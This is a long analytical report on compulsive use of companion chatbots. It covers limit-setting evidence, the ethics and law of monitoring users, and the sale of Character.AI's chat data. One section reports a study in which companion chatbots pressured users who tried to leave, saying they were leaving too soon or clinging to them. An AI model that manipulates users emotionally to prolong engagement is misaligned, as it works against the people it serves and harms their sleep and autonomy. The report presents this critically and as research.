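The researchers randomly assigned 557 people to three groups. One group got the full program, which combined education about maladaptive daydreaming, exercises to build motivation, mindfulness meditation and self-monitoring. Another got everything except self-monitoring. The third went on a waiting list and relied on online support as usual. According to the trial's registry entry, University of Haifa's *Can Mindfulness and Self-monitoring Improve Control Over Maladaptive Daydreaming?*, the researchers told this group that the program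 would start in three months and asked them to cut down on their daydreaming as best they could in the meantime.

Both program groups improved significantly, while the waiting group didn't. The effects were large for symptoms, how often people daydreamed and how well they functioned. With the full program, 39 percent of people improved reliably, meaning by more than errors in the questionnaire would explain. For 24 percent, the improvement was clinically significant, which usually means they also ended up in the normal range. The gains were still there six months later.

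Self-monitoring helped in the short term, but by the end, people who hadn't monitored themselves were doing just as well. This is a little discouraging for usage dashboards, a form of self-monitoring that requires even less effort from the user.

The results probably look better than a service could expect from a referral. Only 353 of the 557 people finished (the published group sizes add up to 364, so one of the figures must be wrong). If the 39 percent refers to those who finished, a third of the 557 were assigned to the full program, and nobody who dropped out improved, then only about one in four of those assigned to it improved reliably. The outcomes came from questionnaires, and people on a waiting list know they aren't getting treatment, so hope may account for part of the difference. If the waiting group started the program after three months as promised, there was no untreated group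 to compare with at six months.

Newer evidence comes mostly from single cases. In *A Cognitive Approach to Maladaptive Daydreaming*, Shanbhag and Pothiyil (2024) report treating one patient, whose questionnaire score fell from 66 to 32, below the cutoff of 40. *Navigating the diagnostic challenges of maladaptive daydreaming* describes a 17-year-old who gradually improved in hospital but kept having daydreaming episodes. Some patients get better without treatment, so neither case shows that the treatment worked. In *Excessive daydreaming is strongly linked to widespread mental health disorders*, Petrova (2026) writes that clinicians still need to develop and test targeted therapies.

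The kind of help may matter. A position paper by Soffer-Dudek and colleagues calls non-specific therapy for maladaptive daydreaming ineffective and targeted treatment promising. Part of the case against non-specific therapy is that many patients say it didn't help them. But people it helped have less reason to join a forum or volunteer for research, so it may work better than these reports suggest.

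All the participants in the online program came from a support forum, where they had gone because they thought they had a problem. Paul, who has deleted the app four times, also thinks he has one. A user who has never thought of cutting back might close the link without reading it.

### Limits that people set for themselves

A service can invite people to choose their own limits. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) studied 4,328 people in Finland who had opened accounts on a gambling site and mainly played slots. The site asked some of them, chosen at random, to limit their deposits. Of those it asked during registration, 45 percent set a limit, compared with 6.5 percent of those it never asked. Yet over the next 90 days, the people it had asked lost about as much as the others, and this was also true among the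 most active tenth of customers.

One reason may be that customers could raise or remove their limits after a seven-day delay, and roughly a third of those who had set a limit did so. They lost more than those who left their limits alone. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that raising a limit may be a sign of a gambling problem.

The most useful thing about voluntary limits might be that a chatbot service can see how often people override them. If Paul set a midnight limit and overrode it every night for a month, he would leave a record of failed attempts to stop, even if he never deleted anything. Nadia might override hers once, to finish a chapter on a Friday.

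Most people ignore an invitation to set a limit that comes later. *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers* (Heirene and Gainsbury, 2021) reports a trial with 26,560 Australian bettors. Within five days, 0.71 percent of those who got a message about deposit limits had set a limit, compared with 0.08 percent of those who didn't get one. It made no difference whether the message described the tool, mentioned its benefits to other people or promised benefits to the reader. People who set limits went on to bet less than people who didn't, but they had chosen to set them and may have been about to cut down anyway.

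### China's limits on play

Users can't remove a limit that the government imposes. In November 2019, China restricted people under 18 to 90 minutes of online gaming a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) analyzed seven billion hours of play records from the 11 weeks before and after the change. They defined heavy gaming as playing for more than four hours a day on six days of a week, and found no evidence that the restrictions reduced it.

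Heavy play rose from 0.77 percent to 0.88 percent of accounts in an average week. Zendle and colleagues don't attribute the rise to the limits, because it was far smaller than the change they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. Heavy play also rose more in several other countries over the same weeks, including Belgium and Sweden.

The study is weaker evidence about minors than its size suggests, because the records don't include anyone's age. The games company Tencent reported that minors accounted for only 6.4 percent of play time on its games in China in September 2020, though their share may have been higher before the limits began. If minors made up 6.4 percent of heavy players in this study and all of them had stopped, heavy play would have fallen from 0.77 to about 0.72 percent, a smaller change than the ordinary variation from week to week. The records also came mainly from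 the games of small companies, which may not have enforced the rule, and some teenagers may have moved to these games from stricter ones.

In 2021 China cut the online gaming allowance for under-18s to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. For *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (2025), Zhou, Liao and colleagues surveyed 2,715 young people with an average age of almost 11. They report that 93.6 percent complied and that average gaming time fell from 60 to 44 minutes a day. These figures are hard to reconcile if they refer only to online games, because the rule allows three hours in a week without public holidays, or about 26 minutes a day. Zhou and colleagues say the reported time may include offline games, which the rule didn't cover. Play was also already restricted before the 2021 rule, under limits in force since 2019.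 Xiao, in *Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time*, criticized an earlier study of the 2021 rule for leaving out those limits.

Limits that reduce screen time may not improve the rest of a person's life. Wang's *Restricting Video Games in China* compared high school students under 18 with students aged 18 and 19, whom the gaming limits didn't cover. The younger group's internet use fell by 56 minutes a day relative to the older group's, but their studying, grades and health didn't measurably improve, and their self-reported well-being declined slightly. The survey included fewer than a thousand people of this age in each round, so it could have missed modest benefits. In separate exam data from one city, scores dipped slightly once students turned 18 and the limits ended, but only in some groups, such as those in areas with good internet access, so the limits may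 have helped a few students a little.

Wang also mentions reports that about a third of minors got around the rule by using a parent's account. Paul wouldn't need to borrow an account, because he could open another chatbot app.

A nighttime block would fit his problem better than a daily limit. From 2011 to 2021, South Korea barred people under 16 from playing online games between midnight and early morning. Zendle and colleagues cite an analysis of self-reports suggesting that the law didn't reduce playing time. But total playing time is the wrong measure for judging a nighttime block, because someone who played just as long but finished by midnight might still sleep better.

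### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in 2025. Parents can set hours when a teenager can't use it, and OpenAI can notify them if it detects signs that the teenager is in acute distress. Character.AI introduced a weekly summary that shows parents how much time their child spends on the service and which characters the child talks to most.

A summary of hours would look the same for a teenage Nadia as for a teenage Paul. But parents can know things the company doesn't, such as whether their child gets up for school, so a vague alert could be much more useful to them than to the company. The gambling trials are little help in judging these alerts because they tested contact with customers, not families. The Chinese experience gives some reason to doubt the alerts would work, since a parent who lends a child an account may not act on a warning either. If a child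 turned to a chatbot because of trouble at home, an alert could make that trouble worse.

### Sudden loss of access

Companies have taken companions away from large numbers of people at once, though usually not to treat anyone.

In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play. Users complained that their companions had become cold or felt like strangers. The company restored the feature the next month for people who had joined before the change. Later that year the companion app Soulmate shut down. Some of its users grieved as they would for a person, and some tried to rebuild their companions on other services.

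This grief is good evidence that a shutdown can hurt people, including people like Nadia whose use was doing them no harm. But we can learn little from it about whether losing access helps people like Paul, because those who felt relieved or started going to bed earlier had less reason to post. One of the teenagers in the Reddit study quit Character.AI after its filters began blocking hugs, so an unwelcome change can sometimes end a habit the person wanted to end.

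By contrast, some people in the week-long role-play study were more depressed after a week without the chatbot, though this may just have been earlier problems returning.

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat in late November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower that limit. Four weeks' notice is better than none for someone who wants to say goodbye to a character, but the deadline was the same for a teenager who chatted once a week as for one who had talked to the same character every night for two years.

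### Gradual withdrawal

The case for withdrawing a chatbot gradually is that it gives people time to replace it. Paul could finish his story, save a copy and try writing the next one himself, which is the kind of substitute that role-players on Reddit recommended. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night could start seeing more of other people before losing it. The online program for daydreamers took a similar approach by teaching people skills to control a habit that no one else could have taken away.

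But cutting down requires the control that Paul lacks. He might stay up until three again in any permitted session, and some people find it easier to stop completely. The Reddit accounts are too few to show which method works better. The gambling breaks also suggest that a restriction may lose most of its effect once it ends.

A plan for Paul should probably make his finishing time earlier without cutting his total hours at first. If the service closed the story half an hour earlier each week, his finishing time would move from 3 a.m. to 11 p.m. in eight weeks. The service could end each session at the end of a scene and let him slow the schedule down, but not cancel it at 2 a.m. It should also let him leave whenever he wants, without a farewell message like Character.AI's.

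A company could test such a plan by inviting people who want to cut down and randomly assigning them to a gradual schedule, an immediate stop or their usual access. For several months, it would need to ask them about their sleep, classes, friendships and use of other chatbots. Its own records would show Paul logging off at eleven even if he had continued the story in another app.

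## The ethics and law of monitoring and intervening

If a plan moves Paul's finishing time from three in the morning to eleven at night, someone has decided that he ought to stop at eleven. If Paul asked for the plan, he made that decision himself. But a service that helped only people who asked would miss everyone who has never thought of quitting. To find them, it would have to keep a long record of private conversations and then tell some adults that their hobby had gone too far.

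### Who decides that use is harmful?

The case for letting users decide for themselves is that harm depends on what the chatbot replaces, which they know better than anyone else. People also disagree about what makes a good life. Someone who prefers a fictional romance to dating may have thought carefully about that choice.

Users can misjudge how much time they spend, like the daydreamer who thought their sessions lasted a few minutes when some ran as long as an hour and a half. A service can correct this kind of mistake by showing users their hours, and let them decide what to do.

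A clinician can ask about sleep, work and friends, and may notice that depression explains the trouble better than the chatbot does. Clinicians also don't earn more when the patient keeps chatting. However, they have no agreed diagnosis to apply, and they never meet most users. Their expertise is in impairment, so they have no special authority on whether writing a fantasy story with a chatbot is a good use of an evening.

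The company that runs the chatbot has the conversation records and can act the same night a problem appears. But its authority over its customers is limited to what they have agreed to, and it makes money when they stay.

A government can bind every company at once, so careful companies don't lose customers to careless ones. But it has to write one rule for millions of people, and it may have its own views about how they should live. Under Chinese rules that took effect in July 2026, AI services may not "induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage users' real interpersonal relationships", according to TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’* (2026). Officials who apply the rule have to decide which relationships are real. Its defenders can reply that it limits what companies do and leaves users free to love whatever they like. That reply is good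 if officials look at a chatbot's design, such as whether it discourages people from seeing friends, but not if they treat every attached user as a violation.

Users can judge their own lives while clinicians work out which warning signs are reliable, governments set rules for companies, and companies offer help. The hard case is an adult who says he is fine when the company's data suggest he isn't.

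### When an adult says no

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may force a person to do something only to prevent harm to others, not for the person's own good. Paul's missed classes mainly hurt Paul, so on Mill's view a service could warn him or argue with him, but it shouldn't lock him out for his own sake.

Impaired control complicates this, because Paul seems to disagree with himself when he deletes the app in the afternoon and reinstalls it at midnight. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a similar conflict in an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. Joel Feinberg, another philosopher, distinguished "hard" paternalism, which overrides voluntary choices, from "soft" paternalism, which restricts a choice only when it isn't really voluntary. If Paul sets a midnight limit while calm and the service enforces it at two in the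 morning, the service is carrying out his own decision.

It isn't obvious, though, that a service should follow what Paul wants in the afternoon over what he wants at midnight. He might have deleted the app because his roommate laughed at it, and his enjoyment of the story at midnight is real too. He deleted it four times, which makes that explanation less likely. A service can test it by asking him on a quiet afternoon which limit he wants and letting him change it after a day's delay.

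Trouble stopping also varies in degree, and most people who struggle to control a habit can still understand and weigh their situation. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, an unwise decision doesn't by itself show that a person is unable to decide. Impaired control is therefore a good reason to enforce a limit Paul chose, but a poor reason to impose one he has considered and refused.

Supporters of hard paternalism can point to seat belts. Many countries require even unwilling drivers to wear them, because wearing one is almost no trouble and the injuries may be permanent. A student who fails a year may likewise never get to repeat it. But a two-hour limit would take a third of Nadia's evening, and the evidence that limits help people like Paul is much weaker than the evidence for seat belts.

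A company might reply that it isn't overriding anyone. A bartender who stops serving a drunk customer doesn't violate the customer's rights, and Paul has no right to talk to his knight at 2 a.m. The comparison works well for a pause until morning but less well for closing an account, because the company, unlike the bartender, holds two years of the customer's stories and a character he loves.

A company also doesn't have to justify paternalism to stop trying to keep Paul using the chatbot, because turning off messages that invite him back doesn't override any of his choices.

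### Why minors are treated differently

Adults already make many decisions for children, including when they go to bed. A limit on chatting therefore takes less freedom from a 12-year-old than from Nadia. Children also have less practice at judging long-term costs, and they can't meaningfully consent to a company studying their conversations. These reasons hold even though research hasn't established that chatbots harm minors more than adults.

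The case against close supervision is strongest for older teenagers, because a rule that suits an eight-year-old may do real damage to a 17-year-old. For example, a 16-year-old may be asking a chatbot instead of his parents about being gay because they would throw him out if they knew. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children a right to privacy and requires governments to respect children's growing ability to exercise their rights.

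A service also has to know who is a minor. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in late 2025, but many children give a false age. In October 2026, state officials warned that the company may have filed children's data as adults' data (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). Checking documents or faces would identify more of these children, but it would also require collecting more information about everyone else.

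Age is a rough guide to vulnerability. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article in a Chinese social science journal, Dong and Wang (2026) criticize China's new rules for relying on a single criterion to identify vulnerable users. They want the rules to consider mental condition as well. That could help a severely depressed 30-year-old, but the service would first have to learn or guess that the person was depressed.

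### Why monitoring needs a long record

A service can detect talk of suicide in a single message, but harmful immersion shows only over weeks or months. Nguyen and colleagues make the same point about overreliance and argue that a service should respond to recurring patterns, not isolated signals. One comforting reply may be appropriate, while hundreds that encourage someone to withdraw from people may not be.

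This makes good monitoring more intrusive than bad monitoring. A crude alert for late-night use needs only one evening of data. To detect that Paul keeps trying to quit, a service has to keep his data for a year, despite several requests to delete it. To distinguish his own despair from that of his knight character, it may also have to process a story he has never shown anyone.

Monitoring adds labels to users' data, even if it collects nothing beyond the chats the company already stores so that the story can continue. Without labels, someone who wanted to find lonely people would have to search millions of chat histories. A list of accounts flagged for emotional dependence would make most of that search unnecessary.

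### The sale of Character.AI's chats

The danger became real on October 12, 2026, when Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy. A bankrupt company sells what it owns to pay its creditors, and much of what Character.AI owned was records of conversations. The company had 12 million monthly users worldwide, who typically spent two hours a day on the platform, according to a filing by the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026).

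Many of those users had reason to think that their chats were private. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by two consumer groups in which a character posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay between them. In its written policy, the company told users that it didn't sell personal information for money, but it reserved the right to transfer their data if the business was sold. The Justice Department's office called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that Character.AI had updated it in July, when it was already looking for a buyer.

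At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge on how a sale would affect users. Ally Nguyen (2026) reports in *Keeping Kids Safe* that Lucy Thompson, a data privacy specialist, was appointed.

On November 16, Character.AI signed a contract with a bidder called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the terms. The chats would move to the buyer without anyone asking users for consent again. Character.AI's promises in the contract about consent and age checks would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after that.

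#### The attorneys general's objection

A week later, 42 attorneys general from both parties asked the court to reject these terms. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) sets out their case. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, at least 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The chats included sexual conversations and talk of self-harm and eating disorders. Each chat was linked to the user's profile and internet address, and to a risk score if the company had flagged the user.

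The attorneys general objected that the buyer could ignore requests to delete data, use the chats for any purpose, and resell them without telling users or the court. They argued that bankruptcy doesn't free a company from privacy law, including the federal rule against sharing information about children under 13 without a parent's verified permission. They wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

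They also complained that the bidder had existed for only one day when Character.AI chose it, and that its contract named no investors. Character.AI then disclosed that the bidder had backing from an investment firm, Octave Advisors. The judge approved the bidder as lead bidder on November 24, according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*.

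#### The December terms and the company's reply

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the buyer will not receive the accounts of under-18s or any data associated with them. Adults' chats will move with the platform. The court was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

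The company says it is selling to a new owner who will run the service, not to a data buyer, and who needs the chat histories so that people can keep their accounts and characters. This argument is serious because losing a companion can hurt, as Soulmate's users found, and Nadia would probably rather have her story under a new owner than lose it.

But the argument applies only to people who still use the service. Character.AI had 12 million monthly users worldwide and more than 21 million accounts in the United States, so at least 9 million American accounts must have been idle in a typical month, unless many people were using several accounts. Someone who tried the app once in 2024 and confided in a "therapist" gains nothing from uninterrupted service.

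Excluding under-18s meets one of the states' main demands, though it can't protect children who registered as adults. The announcement also describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards. A commitment in a press release protects users much less than a condition in a court order, because they can't easily enforce it.

Experts disagreed about how well users would be protected. Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley in October that a buyer would be bound by the old privacy policy until users agreed to a change. The attorneys general, who objected after the contract became public, said its terms did not require this. Saubestre thought users should at least have to opt in before their data moved. An opt-in would suit both sides fairly well, because Nadia could agree the next time she logged in and data from idle accounts would not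 move.

The risk scores matter most for monitoring. Public accounts of the sale don't explain what the scores measure, and the scores may have nothing to do with immersion. But their inclusion in the sale shows that a company can sell records it made to protect people. If Character.AI had kept a list of people who couldn't stop chatting, that list could have been auctioned too.

### Safeguards

Privacy advocates and officials have proposed several protections, each of which makes monitoring safer and most of which make it less effective.

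| Safeguard | What it could mean for Paul | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The service asks him separately whether it may look for signs of trouble | People who see no problem may refuse |
| Minimal data | It keeps his finishing times and a count of his returns, but no text | It misses trouble that appears only in his words |
| Processing on the device | His phone notices that his nights are getting later and tells only him | He may lose the history when he changes phones or deletes the app |
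| Deletion | The nightly times disappear after three months | Slow changes and old attempts to quit disappear too |
| No marketing | Nobody may use the record to sell him anything or draw him back | He can't see whether the company complies |

A line in the terms of use is not enough for consent, because people accept those terms long before anyone thinks of selling their chats. A service could ask for consent after the first week, when a user knows what the conversations are like, and promise not to penalize anyone who refuses. Paul might well agree, since he already wants to stop. If few users agreed, detection would be noticeably weaker, but companies could still send everyone the mildest reminders without profiling anyone.

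Collecting as little data as possible looks the most promising, because the best single count, failed attempts to leave, can be made without reading the chats. A year of Paul's finishing times is 365 numbers, which could still embarrass him if they leaked, but far less than a year of his stories would. Removing names from the stories wouldn't solve the problem, because, as Saubestre points out, months of detailed chat can identify a person even without a name.

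Processing on the device would prevent the kind of sale that the attorneys general opposed, since the company would have no score to sell. Nguyen and colleagues ran their detectors on their own computers, so detection doesn't have to involve another firm. But a phone is much less powerful than a research computer, and processing on the device would also make it harder for outsiders to check how often the alerts were wrong.

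Deleting data conflicts with the need for a long record. One compromise, for people who have agreed to it, is to discard the nightly times after three months and keep only a yearly count of returns. If Paul asks, the company should delete the count too, even if he is on his fifth attempt to quit, because otherwise it would still hold a record of him after he left.

A ban on marketing matters because a list of people who struggle to stop could be used to target them with offers, and they may respond. Rijo (2026), in *What the therapist bot heard*, reports a warning from the Consumer Federation of America that advertising firms and data brokers could exploit Character.AI's chats. Rijo also covers the states' October filing, which asked for advertising opt-outs that apply to a whole account rather than one device, and for a ban on training models on chats beyond what users had agreed to. A company's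 promise to follow such limits should also bind later owners, because the company may not exist in two years.

### Asking a company to reduce its own use

A company that never sells its users' records still has a reason to misuse them, because longer sessions can bring in more advertising money, more subscriptions and a higher valuation from investors. The best evidence that companion apps work against people trying to leave comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues.

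In a study of 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps, the chatbots on five of the apps answered roughly four in ten goodbyes with emotional pressure. They might say that the user was leaving too soon, hint at something the user would miss, or describe themselves grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, designed for well-being, did none of this, so a chatbot can evidently accept a goodbye without pressuring the user.

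The researchers then tested such replies in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. The most effective replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye as a plain farewell did. Curiosity and anger explained this better than enjoyment. People who get a plain farewell send almost nothing afterward, so 14 times as many may still be only a few messages. The participants had no long relationship with the chatbot, and the researchers didn't measure their sleep. But Paul says goodnight at one and wants to know what happens next, so a few more messages could easily turn into another chapter.

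The study doesn't prove that anyone designed the chatbots to be clingy. A language model trained on romantic fiction may produce clingy lines without being designed to. The company is still responsible for these lines once it knows about them, but it has little reason to remove them if it judges its chatbots by how long people stay.

The company may also have financial reasons not to keep Paul talking, though. He pays a flat subscription, and every reply uses computing power the company pays for, so in the short run it might save money if he went to bed. De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to quit the app and to criticize it. According to Smalley, lawsuits from at least seven families over suicides or mental health harms hastened Character.AI's financial decline.

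Fear of lawsuits may also lead a company to flag too many people and close their accounts, because a lawyer can point to a missed case more easily than to a thousand novelists who lost their characters when their accounts were closed. Telling the company to care more about safety wouldn't prevent these mistaken closures.

Defenders of company monitoring reply that nobody else can see the pattern. Paul's friends are asleep, his doctor sees him once a year and his university knows only that he is absent. This is a strong argument against the view that companies should not monitor at all. A company that knows its product keeps someone up every night hardly shows that person more respect by pretending not to know.

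It is somewhat overstated, however. Paul's phone can also detect when he stops typing, and it can track his use of a second chatbot app, which the first company can't. The phone's software could show him his finishing times without any information about the knight. Only the chatbot company can read the story, but the story is also the most private and least reliable part of the evidence.

When the company has to monitor users, others can check how it does so. It could publish its rules for alerts in advance, assign the monitoring to staff whose pay doesn't depend on usage, and let outside researchers interview a sample of the people it flags. An auditor could also check what its chatbots say when people try to leave. These measures don't remove the conflict of interest, but they make it easier to detect.

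### Matching the response to the evidence

The more intrusive a response is, the surer a service should be before using it. Suppose that a response does an amount of good B to someone in trouble and an amount of harm C to someone who is fine, and that a share p of the flagged people are in trouble. It does more good than harm on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C).

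The values below are invented, but they show how the rule works.

| Response | Good to Paul (B) | Harm to Nadia (C) | Share of alerts that must be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Imposed limit | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Call to a parent | 10 | 40 | 80% |

With the accuracy and prevalence assumed earlier, about 32 percent of a monitor's alerts would be correct. That would justify a reminder but not a limit. A follow-up question about the user's life offline could raise the figure to 79 percent, which is enough to justify a limit but just below the threshold for a call.

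The formula has two weaknesses. First, B depends on whether the response works. If limits don't help people like Paul, they aren't justified even when he is certain to be in trouble. Second, the formula adds up benefits and harms across people. Nadia could fairly object to losing a friend's trust or a favorite character because someone else gains more. For severe responses, a person should therefore review the individual case, even if the response does more good than harm on average.

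Collecting evidence has its own downside, which should be included in C. It would make no sense to read six months of someone's fantasies just to decide whether to suggest a break.

**A reminder** requires very little evidence, because if Nadia gets one by mistake, she can close it and carry on. A service could send one to anyone who has finished two hours later than usual on weeknights for a month, or to everyone at midnight. It should be based only on times of use, be easy to dismiss, and leave no mark on the account.

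**A limit** on use needs much more justification. For an adult, the service should have signs of repeated failure to stop, the person's own report that sleep or work is suffering, and the person's agreement. If Paul agrees to stop at midnight, the service may make the limit hard to remove at 11:55 p.m. and easy to remove the next afternoon. If he has thought about it and says no, the service can keep offering help but should leave the decision to him. For children, parents or lawmakers can reasonably set quiet hours without evidence about each child, because a general bedtime doesn't imply that any particular child has a problem.

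**A call to a parent** is hard to justify for harmful immersion alone. If Paul is 20, his mother has no more right to his chat records than to his medical records, unless he has named her as someone to contact. If he is 15, a call might be right when several kinds of evidence point to serious harm, a trained person has reviewed them, and milder steps have failed. The service should normally tell him first and ask whether a call would put him in danger at home. The caller should describe the concern, such as chatting until 3 a.m. on school nights, but not reveal what he wrote.

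Much more is at stake when someone is in immediate danger of suicide. If B were 1,000 instead of 10, the same call would do more good than harm even if fewer than 4 percent of alerts were correct. That is a reason for a separate emergency procedure, but it doesn't lower the standard for someone who merely stays up too late.

### The law in late 2026

Current laws mostly require services to look for suicidal thoughts, not harmful immersion. The strictest privacy rules limit how a service could look for either.

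| Law | What it requires | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 243 | A procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts; break reminders for known minors | Identifying users in reports to the state |
| New York, General Business Law, Article 47 | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm; reminders that the companion isn't human | No specific limits on monitoring |
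| China, interim measures on human-like AI | Avoiding designs that induce dependence | Giving chat data to third parties; romantic roles with children |
| EU, General Data Protection Regulation | No duty to look for dependence | Processing health data without explicit consent or another listed ground |
| EU, AI Act | No duty to look for dependence | Recognizing emotions from a voice, face or other biometric data; harmful manipulation |

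**California's** law, in effect since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must also report the number of referrals each year. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. If Paul were a teenager and started chatting at midnight, the law wouldn't require a reminder until 3 a.m., when he was logging off.

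**New York's** law, in effect since November 2025, comes closer to requiring monitoring, because operators must make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help. They must also remind users of any age that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during it. Paul already knows he is talking to a chatbot. Neither state requires a company to look for lost sleep, failed attempts to quit or withdrawal from friends.

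**China's** rules go further on dependence. Five government agencies issued them on April 10, 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and they took effect on July 15. According to a translation by the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa (2026), they cover services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in a continuing emotional exchange. These include companion apps, and TechRadar reports that such chatbots must undergo safety evaluations.

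The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published for comment explicitly required providers to detect dependence. They were to assess users' emotions and level of dependence while protecting their privacy, intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction, and suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use. A draft isn't binding, so the most relevant duty in force is the ban on inducing dependence. That ban also encourages monitoring, because a company that never checks for dependence will struggle to show that it isn't causing any.

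The Chinese rules also bar providers from giving users' interaction data to third parties, according to GMT8 Press's *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). A rule like this would have given the American attorneys general a clearer argument than a vague privacy policy did, but it might not stop a buyer from taking over the whole company, and it does not keep the data from the state.

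**In the EU**, the main obstacle to monitoring is the General Data Protection Regulation. It gives special protection to data about physical or mental health, and the EU's highest court has held that this can extend to sensitive facts that someone could only infer. A list of the times when Paul sent messages isn't health data in itself, but a score that marks him as probably compulsive may well be, and the company would then usually need his explicit consent. The regulation also limits fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. Locking Paul out of his account might count as one, while sending him a reminder almost certainly wouldn't.

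The EU's AI Act adds rules on emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. The rules therefore cover software that detects sadness in Paul's voice, but not software that detects it in his typed messages. The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A university that gave its students a talking companion could violate this ban by analyzing their voices, even if it only wanted to know who was lonely.

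The Act also bans manipulative techniques that substantially distort people's behavior and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that begs Paul every night to keep chatting, until he fails his course, might violate this ban. Begging him once probably wouldn't, and it would be hard to prove which message caused him to fail.
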